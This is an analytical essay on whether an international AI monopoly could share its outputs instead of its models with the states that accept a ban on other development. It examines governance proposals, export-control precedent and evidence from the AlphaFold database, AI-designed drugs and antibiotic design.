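# Sharing the products of an international AI monopoly instead of its AI systems

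## The proposal to share an international laboratory's results and keep its models closed

Output-only sharing is a proposed way of dividing the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence among states. It is meant for plans that would allow only a single international laboratory to build AI above an agreed limit. States that accept the ban would receive the laboratory's outputs. An output is a finished result that someone produces with an AI system and others can use without it, such as a protein structure, a candidate drug, a weather forecast, a proof or a program. The laboratory would keep the model, and so would keep the capability to produce new outputs at will. States could not put their own questions to the model from outside the laboratory.

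A state that gives up the right to build the most powerful AI will want something in return, but giving it the AI would defeat the purpose of the ban. The laboratory could share its results instead, since many are useful, most are harmless, and copying them costs almost nothing. However, the results might not satisfy the states that receive them, and some results might spread a dangerous ability beyond the laboratory.

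### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the plainest description of the sole developer. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people at most paid work.) States would found the consortium by treaty, gather leading researchers in one very secure facility, and make all other advanced AI development illegal. The paper suggests forbidding any training run outside the consortium that uses more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Cloud companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run, would have to refuse larger ones. Later, the members would also track specialised AI chips and deny them to states outside the treaty. The limit would have to come down over time because better algorithms get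 more out of the same computing power.

Much of AI lies outside this monopoly. Narrow systems, which do one job such as reading medical images or spotting fraud, could continue everywhere. The 2023 limit is also out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Anyone can download both models, and a ban on new training would not remove existing copies. So the sole developer's results would have to be better than what a member state could already produce by running these models on its own computers.

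Hausenloy and colleagues make their argument about benefits in only a few paragraphs. Any state could join, partly because a ban with gaps would fail and partly because most states would otherwise be bystanders in the AI race. The treaty would set up a mechanism for dividing the benefits fairly among members. The first benefits would be scientific, since the consortium would begin with narrow systems for particular research problems. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its early results to extend those of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They also mention a cure for cancer and longer lives. Before a result left the laboratory, someone would have to verify that it posed no safety risk. Supplying it to another member would then cost little or nothing, so every member could have it, which gives states another reason to join.

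The proposal doesn't specify who would do the verifying or by what test. It does describe one result that should worry the verifier. If the consortium found a way to match today's performance with a much smaller model, anyone who applied the same method to the largest existing models might make them far more powerful. The proposal therefore calls for thorough vetting of the consortium's research before it goes to other researchers, including those in member states.

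Sharing results is also only the first stage of the proposal. Once narrow systems have automated parts of science, the consortium would move on to general-purpose AI if it judged its systems safe enough. Member states might then deploy these general systems themselves, and the problem would become how to divide the profits. The proposal describes "enormous economic value" at this stage, not the scientific one, because general systems could automate a large share of the work that people now do. A consortium that only ever shared results would therefore withhold what its designers seem to regard as the larger benefit. The proposal cites economic benefits and greater safety as strong incentives for states to join even without access to the consortium's internal research, but it doesn't test that claim, and it sets aside the political feasibility of the ban.

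### Five things a state could receive

"Sharing the benefits of AI" can mean handing over very different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. A state could receive:

- Outputs, such as the public database of protein structures that AlphaFold predicted. The recipient can use every entry but cannot make a new one.
- Access, which is permission to put one's own questions to a model that someone else holds. A ChatGPT subscription is access. OpenAI runs the model and can refuse a question or close the account.
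- Models, to copy, run and alter. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, report that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2, from the American company Meta, and similar models hundreds of millions of times.
- Development resources: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has published one such proposal. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) calls on the G7 countries to develop frontier models jointly, starting with a shared cluster of computers for public-interest research.
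- Money. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2019, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever passed a very high threshold.

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort the options into three approaches: sharing resources, sharing access (which for them includes downloadable models) and sharing financial proceeds. These correspond to what goes into an AI system, the system itself and the profit it earns. Sharing results is not a separate category. Scientific breakthroughs appear in a box in the chapter on access, as a possible effect of wider AI use.

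This is a little surprising, since Claire Dennis also co-wrote the consortium paper, which puts results first. The GovAI paper was probably written with today's world in mind, where many developers compete and a state that wants a particular result can buy access to a model and try to produce it. Under a monopoly with closed models, the state can't do this, so it has to bargain over the result separately.

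Sharing outputs instead of systems also changes which objections apply. The GovAI paper warns that benefit sharing can increase risk where it lets more people develop or use powerful systems, because some will misuse them and because more competition may push developers to cut corners on testing. Most outputs don't help people develop or use such systems, though a single output can itself be dangerous. The paper also warns that a state may come to rely on a foreign model for its economy and public services, and the model's owner can then coerce it by threatening to cut off access. Nobody can withdraw a protein structure once it is published, although the sole developer could still withhold the next one.

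Their point about infrastructure applies fully here. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of the population was online in 2023, so many of them could not use a model even if access were free. Countries often need more than an internet connection to benefit from a model's outputs. A candidate drug is worth little to a country that cannot test it, manufacture it or pay someone else to. Such a country lacks absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, skills, factories and money needed to turn an output into a benefit.

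The laboratory could share its results through a standing release, publishing a fixed set of results for everyone, or it could answer individual requests. A health ministry that can request a vaccine design against a local strain has partial access to the AI system, through the laboratory's staff. The argument that results can be copied at little expense applies only to the standing release, because each new answer takes computing time and expert attention, and somebody has to decide whose request goes first.

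Some outputs are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. The sole developer could handle these through managed access, releasing a result only to vetted recipients, often with different levels of detail for different groups. The term is slightly misleading, because recipients get access to the result but not to the model.

### What other plans offer

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the consortium paper, later founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, and helped write a longer plan called A Narrow Path. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, he presented the plan as a way for humanity to survive superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and flourish afterwards. The plan has three phases. The first aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and the second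 creates international institutions to keep that arrangement stable. Humanity lays the foundations for transformative AI under human control only in the third phase. In the early phases, a state gets mostly safety, for itself and everyone else, while the end of disease and extreme poverty comes later.

The most specific list of rewards is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note whose author calls it work in progress and expects to be wrong on many details. The model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Countries that stay outside but remain "in good standing", meaning that they verifiably train nothing above 10²⁷ operations without permission and attack no member, would receive four things:

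1. cheap, restricted access to models through an API, a connection that lets outside software send questions to them;
2. the right to trade in products that AI has made;
3. a commitment that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty;
4. a slice of the equity, from a reserve of 10% that the project would divide half equally by country and half by population.

Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The scheme does include outputs, but as goods for sale, and Forethought does not expect them to be enough on their own to make the bargain work.

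The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have no sole developer at first. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²², while existing models stay in use. A globally monitored development project is one possible condition for lifting the ban later. To encourage states to join, Scher and colleagues suggest offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives more detail in a follow-up post on states that stay outside: members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications, and poorer members would get technical assistance and help with costs. A general halt yields no new frontier results to share, so time on supervised computers is the natural offer. It is also more generous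 than sharing only outputs in one respect, since members can choose what to produce.

None of these plans offers outputs as the only reward, and even the consortium paper anticipates sharing more than outputs. A lasting arrangement to share only outputs would therefore be stricter than any of them.

### Goods and know-how in the Bucy report

Export control officials have worked for decades with the idea of selling a product while keeping the ability to make it. An early statement of the idea is the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), often called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who chaired the task force. The Pentagon wanted to know which exports might help Communist countries close the military gap. Separate panels studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors.

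All four panels agreed that what mattered was design and manufacturing know-how, which the task force described as "the detail of how to do things". Its release is irreversible, and it gives the receiver a competence on which to build later gains. A finished product gives the receiver much less, and the panels thought that taking one apart is rarely a good way to discover how its maker currently designs and builds it. They ranked 17 ways technology moves between countries. Turnkey factories, which the seller delivers ready to run, ranked highest, along with joint ventures and licences that include extensive teaching. Sales of products without operating and maintenance data were in the lowest group, close to commercial literature and trade exhibits. The task force wanted the government to stop worrying about most finished goods and concentrate on know-how.

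The Defense Science Board task force made exceptions that apply well to AI. Some products have direct military significance, regardless of how much know-how they convey. The equivalent would be a recipe for a toxic molecule. Others come with so much instruction that selling them also transfers know-how. A third kind is what the task force called "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. An algorithm or a chip design that speeds up AI development might be the equivalent. The task force also recognized that a rival can learn from even a bare product which approaches work, and so stop spending money on the others. And it did not trust promises about how know-how would be used, which is a reason for caution about managed access.

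The report rests on the judgement of officials and company executives rather than on a count of what foreign engineers had learned from American goods, and the task force called the ranking arbitrary. Many of the executives came from firms such as Boeing, Hewlett-Packard and Intel, which stood to gain from freer sales of products. Still, the panels covered four very different industries and reached their main findings independently.

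The larger difficulty is that the analogy with a jet engine does not fit the many AI outputs that are instructions. The buyer of a jet engine can fly with it without learning how to cast a turbine blade, but a synthesis route, a program or a training method is already the detail of how to do something. By the task force's own standard, it belongs with the know-how. Dennis and colleagues also list data among the resources for building AI, including the synthetic data that developers generate with existing models, so a large enough collection of a model's answers could help someone train another model. This is a further reason to be more careful with answers on request than with a standing release.

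### The case for output-only sharing

The argument needs six claims to be true.

1. The danger lies mainly in the capability. Whoever holds a model can ask it for anything, including a weapon. Whoever holds a protein structure has a protein structure. The Bucy exceptions mark the places where this breaks down.

2. The model can stay closed while its results go out. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the RAND Corporation found that preventing determined states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be impossible without government assistance. A sole developer would have governments behind it, and Hausenloy and colleagues want its machines off the internet and its staff in separate compartments. It would also be the most attractive target in the world. They concede, moreover, that broad international recruitment works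 against security.

3. Someone can tell safe results from dangerous ones before release. For a rainfall forecast this seems easy. For a new algorithm it may take as much insight as finding the algorithm did.

4. The results are valuable enough to count as a reward. Here the consortium paper cuts both ways, since it promises medical breakthroughs at the first stage and the great economic gains only when general systems arrive.

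5. Members can make use of what they receive. Cheap copying gets a file to every capital. Absorptive capacity decides what happens next.

6. The prospect of results keeps states from seeking the capability themselves. They would have to believe that the results will keep coming, perhaps for decades. Dennis and colleagues think recipients would be sceptical of such promises, and they point to foreign aid: in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national income. A state may also want a share of the power over AI, and no quantity of results supplies that.

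The third and fourth claims are in tension because a stricter safety check leaves less to share and may remove what the members most want. The GovAI paper describes the same problem with sharing access: the capabilities most relevant to national security might be left out, but the benefits of what remained could be limited. The severity of the conflict depends on how often valuable outputs are also dangerous. If few are, as seems to be the case in structural biology and weather forecasting, the sole developer could release a great deal, but if most are, sharing only outputs would give the members little.

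### Questions for each case

No sole developer exists, so the evidence has to come from comparable cases. AI developers have released or produced protein structures, drug candidates and materials, monsoon forecasts, mathematical proofs, designs for toxic molecules, and algorithms that help to build more AI. Earlier, governments or companies supplied nuclear materials, satellite navigation and Covid-19 vaccines while holding back at least part of the technology. The comparison is imperfect because in most of these cases the recipients remained free to develop the capability, which the ban would forbid. But that freedom shows what states do when they have a choice. The same six questions apply to each case.

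- What did the recipients get? A standing release, answers on request and a physical shipment create different kinds of dependence.
- What did the supplier withhold? Sometimes it kept back the model, sometimes the factory or the manufacturing know-how, and sometimes less than it supposed.
- Who could use the product? Availability to all is compatible with benefits for a few.
- Could the recipients check it? A computer can verify a formal proof in minutes, while a drug candidate may need years of trials. Recipients who cannot check a result have to trust the supplier's competence and good faith.
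- Did it pass on a dangerous ability, either directly or by teaching the recipient how to make more?
- Did the recipients seek the capability anyway? If states that had the product still paid heavily to build their own source of it, the product was not enough for them.

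## The AlphaFold database of predicted protein structures

The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database is the closest example so far of large-scale output-only sharing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most known proteins, and the results have been free to look up online since 2021. DeepMind runs the database with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a publicly funded centre near Cambridge. The large flaw in this example as evidence for the proposal is that DeepMind also gave away the model, so the database's popularity doesn't show that scientists would have been content with the database alone.

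### Predicted structures and their confidence scores

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Their order can be read cheaply from DNA. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment takes months to years and costs $100,000 or more per protein, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have found the structures of about 130,000 different proteins this way, less than 0.1% of the protein sequences on record.

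AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It compares the protein with related proteins in other organisms and finds statistical patterns in their differences. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, for example, they are probably close together in the folded protein. With enough of these clues, few shapes remain plausible. The program outputs a file of coordinates for the protein's atoms. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 points out of 100, and the judges had long considered a score of 90 equal to an experimental result.

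The coordinates alone don't show whether a prediction is right, so each prediction comes with two confidence scores. The first, called pLDDT, gives every amino acid a number from 0 to 100. It estimates how closely the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours match those in the real protein, and a score below 70 is a reason for caution. The second, the predicted aligned error, applies to pairs of amino acids. It estimates how far off one would be, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), if the prediction were laid over the real protein so that the other matched exactly. An error above about 5 is a warning. A protein made of two rigid parts joined by a flexible link can have a pLDDT above 90 almost everywhere and still have a large aligned error between the parts. Users can rely on the predicted shape of each part in that case, but not on how the two are positioned relative to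 each other.

Low confidence scores are common. About 36% of the first predictions for human proteins reached high confidence, according to Fortune (2022). Many of the low-scoring stretches belong to regions that have no fixed shape, so even a low score can be useful to a biologist. High scores are a good guide but don't guarantee that a prediction is right. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* compares the most confident parts of predictions with experimental data for 102 crystal structures, and concludes that predictions speed up experiments but don't replace them. Recipients with the right laboratory equipment can check a prediction by experiment, while others have to take it on trust.

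### Growth of the database

DeepMind published the first 365,000 predictions in July 2021, covering almost all human proteins and those of 20 other species. It added 560,000 in December and passed 200 million in July 2022. Each entry showed a single chain, although many proteins work in pairs or larger groups, called complexes. In March 2026 EMBL-EBI, DeepMind, the chipmaker NVIDIA and Seoul National University began adding predicted complexes. Instruct-ERIC's *Millions of AI-Predicted Structures Added to AlphaFold Database* (2026) reports that they had calculated 30 million and added the 1.7 million high-confidence predictions in which two copies of the same protein join. Another 18 million less certain pairs were to follow as a bulk download. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gave a total of over 260 million predictions on its home page in September 2026.

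The CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone use the data for research or for profit as long as they credit the source. In August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the team that built the database and moved some of its members to other work, but that the database was still online.

The supply of new entries is less secure. Biologists keep discovering proteins, and Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues acknowledge in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (2025) that, before their update, the database had fallen several years behind UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences. Anyone working on a protein discovered in the meantime would have found no entry for it. A sole developer with other priorities could easily let the database fall behind in the same way.

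Outside laboratories have supplied much of the database's recent growth. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*, they contributed over 17 million predictions for bacterial proteins and over 350,000 for viruses. Richard Wheeler's laboratory in Edinburgh sent new predictions for *Trypanosoma* and *Leishmania*, parasites that cause neglected tropical diseases. He says that they improve on many of the existing ones. AlphaFold depends on related sequences, and there are few for such organisms. The contributors could make these predictions because they had the model (EMBL-EBI accepts only datasets made with AlphaFold 2). Under output-only sharing, Wheeler would have had to ask the sole developer for new predictions, and the developer might not have been interested in these parasites.

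### Effects on research

Usage figures are large but rough. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries, while Bertoni and colleagues, writing in the same month, count 4.5 million users of the website. Many of those 4.5 million are presumably the same people on different computers, or visitors who are not researchers.

The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies science and innovation policy, produced the broadest evaluation. The lab acknowledges support from Google DeepMind and says it kept full control of the method, analysis and report. Hassabis and colleagues cite the results as an independent analysis without mentioning the support. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, followed chains of citations through 5 million papers, patents and protein structures. They compared researchers who built on AlphaFold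 2 with others in structural biology, matching the two groups on their earlier careers.

The AlphaFold users submitted new experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate but published only 2.5% more papers. Their new structures also tended to be less like known ones. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold as an ordinary one, but this advantage disappeared at the level of individual researchers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that they can't establish cause, since better-funded laboratories may have adopted the tool sooner. They add that citations show exposure to AlphaFold and probably overstate its use.

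The figure of 45% to 49% looks doubtful because Hill and Stein, who examined all the experimental structures in the public archive, found that the overall rate of new structures has hardly changed since 2021. If AlphaFold had made its many users about 50% more productive, the total should have gone up, unless everyone else slowed down. More likely, the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, and Hill and Stein cite evidence that they did. Structural biologists do use the predictions, mostly as a starting template when they turn raw measurements into a structure, but so far they haven't produced more structures as a result.

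Hill and Stein's main test is better at isolating cause. It compares how research on two groups of proteins changed after the release. Of 570,000 well-studied proteins, 8% already had an experimental structure in 2021, so a prediction added little. For the rest, the prediction was the first structure anyone had seen. Basic research (papers about what proteins do and which diseases they affect, excluding those that merely report a structure) grew by 15% to 40% for the proteins without an earlier structure, relative to the others.

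They found no such shift in an early step of drug discovery, in which researchers test whether small molecules stick to a protein. The estimate is noisy and covers only three years, and drug companies leave much of this testing unpublished. Still, the database seems to have removed one bottleneck but not the next, which matters for a treaty that would promise its members cures.

### Who could use it

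Hassabis and colleagues report over a million database users in low- and middle-income countries, and in February 2026 DeepMind put these countries' share of users at more than a third (TechBriefly 2026). That is a wide reach for a specialised scientific tool, but more than four fifths of the world's people live in those countries, which at the time included China, India and Brazil. The figure is therefore weak evidence of use in a country such as Malawi.

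Publication records are more revealing. From 2019 to 2025, scientists in 152 countries and regions published work related to AlphaFold. If each paper's credit is split among its authors' countries, the United States has about 7,900 papers, China 4,400, Germany and Britain around 1,800 each, Nigeria 14 and Kenya 3. Of course, countries with more scientists publish more of everything, so it is fairer to compare these numbers with the rest of a country's output in the life sciences. For every thousand other papers, Germany published about 17 related to AlphaFold, the United States 14, China 7, India 6, Brazil 4 and Nigeria 1. A free product spread much less evenly than the existing research did. (The smallest counts are unreliable. They give South Sudan nearly as many AlphaFold papers as Nigeria, which probably reflects misread addresses.)

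A country's earlier research strength predicts much of its uptake of AlphaFold. Countries that had spent more on research and published more in the life sciences generally adopted it sooner and produced more research with it. Low-income countries typically started about 21 months after high-income ones. Scientists in weaker research systems mostly worked with partners in strong ones. Exceptions include Mexico and Chile, which had middling research systems beforehand but adopted AlphaFold faster than Germany did.

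*Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption* (Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues, 2026) draws on a meeting of teachers and researchers from several regions to explain why a free website leaves such gaps. Power cuts and slow connections make even the database hard to use reliably. Only a few institutions have computing clusters. Trained staff are scarce, short workshops rarely produce lasting expertise, and much of the teaching material isn't in the local language or about local problems. Some of the writers work at EMBL-EBI and DeepMind and have good reason to celebrate open access, so their conclusion that it isn't enough is somewhat more credible. But many of the others run training programmes and would gain from the funding they recommend.

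Existing training programmes are small. Nji (2026) says in *AlphaFold can help African researchers to do cutting-edge structural biology* that his organisation, BioStruct-Africa, taught 20 people to use AlphaFold in 2024 and 100 in 2025, and hopes to reach 1,000 within a decade. The Sainsbury Laboratory's *Closing the gap* reports that participants' confidence in running AlphaFold rose from 0.8 to 4.2 out of 5 after a two-day workshop. This is encouraging, but only 32 people responded and they rated themselves. Trained people are also hard to keep. *Leveraging AlphaFold for innovation and sustainable health research in Africa* points out that many leave because they lack laboratories and funding.

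Some evidence points the other way. *AI-qualizing Science* reports that lower-ranked universities increased their share of high-impact protein research after AlphaFold. Hassabis and colleagues describe two Turkish undergraduates, Alper and Taner Karagöl, who taught themselves structural biology from online tutorials and have published 15 papers. These gains are compatible with the contrary evidence. A modest university with electricity, journals and a few biologists can gain a lot when it no longer needs a $100,000 experiment. The database lowered the absorptive capacity needed for one step in biology, but the countries furthest behind also lacked the capacity for the other steps.

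### How much was the database and how much the model

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in the same month as the first structures. Anyone whose protein isn't in the database can follow the advice on its home page and run the program themselves. Those without a powerful computer can use ColabFold, which runs AlphaFold 2 through a web browser. So scientists had both the predicted structures and the program that produces them, and their results reflect both.

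Neither evaluation can separate the effect of the database from that of the method. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson start their citation chains from three papers, on the method, its extension to complexes and the database, and report the combined effect. Hill and Stein also pool citations to the method and the database. Their main result is probably closer to the effect of the structures alone, since it concerns ordinary proteins that already had an entry. But one of their examples shows how soon researchers can need more than the entries. The biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how a zebrafish egg recognises sperm. A predicted structure for Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown, led her team to suspect that it joins two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg, and experiments supported the idea. The database then held only single chains, so anyone who wanted AlphaFold's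 prediction of the three proteins together had to run the model.

It is impossible to prove how the credit should be divided between the database and the model, but I can divide it roughly by what each could do. Looking up a known protein requires only the database, and that was probably the most common use by far. The complexes, the better parasite structures and most work on altered proteins required the model.

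### A question the database answers and two it cannot

Suppose a parasitologist in Kampala studies a malaria protein with the catalogue number Q8I3H7, which may protect the parasite against the immune system. She wants to know which parts of the protein are on its surface, where an antibody could reach them. The database has a predicted structure for it, with an average confidence of 85.57. She picks a stretch on the outside that scores above 90 and orders a copy of that piece to test in the laboratory. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require anyone's permission. If she downloaded the parasite's predicted structures in advance, nobody else knows that she looked at this one.

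Samples from patients then turn up a strain in which one amino acid has changed, but the entry describes the standard version. DeepMind could in principle have published the variants as well, but a chain of 400 amino acids has 400 × 19 = 7,600 versions with one change and about 29 million with two. She could run the altered sequence through AlphaFold 2 herself. However, UVA Research Computing, which supports scientists at the University of Virginia, cautions that the model is not validated for analysing mutations, so even with access to it she might get a poor answer. If the protein had been human, the database might have helped her, because it includes results from AlphaMissense, a separate model that DeepMind built to judge which single changes in human proteins cause disease. A supplier can extend a standing release in this way when it can list the questions in advance and thinks they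 are worth answering.

Her colleague, a chemist, wants to know whether a new molecule he has made fits into the protein. No list could already include the answer, because the molecule didn't exist until last week. The database structures also leave out drug molecules, metals and partner proteins, as FEBS Network's *AlphaFold protein structure predictions* explains, and a protein often changes shape when a drug binds to it. He needs someone to run a suitable model on the protein and the molecule together.

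Under output-only sharing, he would have to send the request to the sole developer. Somebody there would check that the combination isn't dangerous, decide how urgent the request is, run the model and send back a structure with its scores. If the fit were poor, he would have to change the molecule and ask again. He would also have shown an unpatented compound to a foreign laboratory. A health ministry that needs one vaccine design could manage with this process, but it would seriously hinder everyday chemistry, where people try hundreds of variants.

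DeepMind's AlphaFold Server, a website where researchers submit questions to a newer model, had made over 8 million predictions by November 2025 for what Hassabis and colleagues describe as thousands of researchers, or at least several hundred each on average. No staff could vet that many by hand, so the international laboratory would have to ration the answers or automate the service. Automating it would give researchers access to the model.

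### AlphaFold 3

The model behind that server is AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind developed with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company it launched in 2021. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, so it can handle questions like the chemist's. This time DeepMind kept the model closed at first. When *Nature* published the method in May 2024, DeepMind did not release the code, and scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through the server, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. The server accepted only a short list of common small molecules, so the chemist could not have entered his new one. The terms also forbade using its predictions to train similar models, which suggests that DeepMind thought the outputs might help someone rebuild the capability.

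More than a thousand scientists signed an open letter objecting that *Nature* had published a claim that other researchers couldn't properly test or build on. Within days DeepMind promised to release the code to academics within six months. It did so in November, and made the model's weights available to academics on request. The scientists had wanted the better model itself, even though they already had a free database of 200 million structures and free, limited access to that model.

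By then others had begun to rebuild it. According to EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?*, strong alternatives appeared within months of the announcement. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the paper, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, with code and weights that companies could use too. DeepMind had described its method in detail, and the experimental structures that such models learn from are public, so these groups didn't need to work backwards from the server's predictions. Withholding the program gave DeepMind a head start of about half a year. A sole developer that wanted to protect a model for decades would have to keep its methods secret as well, which would make it even harder for scientists to judge the results.

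The rebuilding has continued. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) described an atlas of predictions from ESMFold2, an open-source model, that covers far more than AlphaFold's database. A ban on the most powerful AI might not stop this work, since the consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would leave narrow systems legal. In that case, members could still make their own predictions of protein structures, but not results that only the sole developer's most advanced models could produce.

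DeepMind has shared less of its work the closer that work came to a product. It gave away AlphaFold 2 completely, which reportedly caused friction inside Google because the prestige brought so little revenue. It restricted AlphaFold 3 to non-commercial users. Isomorphic Labs has since built what Hassabis and colleagues call a unified drug design engine, which it uses to develop its own medicines and has not released. A state that had accepted the free database in 2021 as its share of the benefits would have no claim on that engine or the drugs developed with it.

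## Drug candidates and predicted materials

A biologist can use a predicted protein structure as soon as she downloads it, but someone still has to make a drug candidate or a predicted crystal and find out whether it works. For a drug, that means years of trials in patients. AI has shortened the design stage a lot and the later stages much less. If a sole developer shared only designs, it would leave most of the cost and waiting to the recipients.

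### Rentosertib, from computer file to patients

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Untreated patients live for a median of two to three years. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that rentosertib is the first drug to reach the last stage of trials after AI both chose its target and designed its molecule. Insilico Medicine is developing the drug for profit rather than sharing it, but its development shows in detail how much work a candidate still needs.

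*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico designed the drug. The company first needed a target, a protein that a drug could block to slow the scarring. Its program PandaOmics ranked possible targets using measurements from patients' tissue, scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. An enzyme called TNIK came first. Biologists had linked it to several scarring processes, but nobody had studied it as a target for IPF.

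A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose shape was known from earlier experiments. Chemists made the most promising ones. These bound tightly to the enzyme, but they barely dissolved, liver enzymes broke them down too fast, and they interfered with how the body processes other drugs. The team reworked the design into rentosertib, which reduced scarring in mice and rats and was safe enough in 78 healthy volunteers.

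The path from target search to candidate took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the industry norm as three to five years. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development from Empirical Screening*, puts the out-of-pocket cost at about $150,000, with the caveat that the industry supplied this figure. The $150,000 is very unlikely to include salaries or the cost of developing the software.

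The first test in patients was a phase 2a trial, a small study of safety with an early look at benefit. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The trial's main measure was the share of patients with at least one adverse event, and the rates were similar, at 72% to 83% on the drug and 71% on placebo. The rates of serious events differed more. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports seven among the 18 patients on the highest dose and three among the 17 on placebo, although Xu and colleagues attributed few serious events to the treatment.

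The hopeful result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). A change of about 80 ml is enough to matter to a patient. The review that gives the $150,000 figure describes this as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, which seems too strong. The groups differed by about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 250 ml. Forced vital capacity was also a secondary measure, and the highest dose had the best result of the three tested.

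Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist outside the project, told Saintsing in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that rentosertib gave no extra benefit to patients who were already taking one of the two standard drugs, and that he would want to know why before starting a larger trial. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine describes a similar trend in patients with and without those drugs, but concedes that the subgroups were very small. About 35 patients were split between four treatments, so there is little evidence for either reading.

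Promising 12-week results have misled IPF researchers before. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that bexotegrast, a drug from the American company Pliant, also slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week trial. The next trial ended early because of harm to patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pliant discontinues late-stage lung disease trial for lead asset after safety review*.

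Rentosertib now faces the same hurdle. McTiernan reports that the phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks, mainly to measure their yearly loss of lung capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose. In the earlier trial, 22 sites took nine months to enrol 71 people. At that rate per site, the new trial would need about 19 months to enrol all its patients and would finish treating them in spring 2029. By then, the trials in patients will have taken about six years, compared with a year and a half to design the drug.

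### Hit rates for antibiotics and protein binders

Most designs fail much earlier than rentosertib, often because nobody can make them. Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, used AI to generate over 36 million molecules that might kill drug-resistant bacteria. For gonorrhoea, the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) picked 80 designs, but chemical suppliers could make only two, one of which worked. For the skin infection MRSA, the group obtained 22 molecules, of which six worked. The best molecule for each disease also reduced infections in mice. Seven working molecules out of 24 is an impressive hit rate, but it excludes the 78 gonorrhoea designs that the suppliers could not make.

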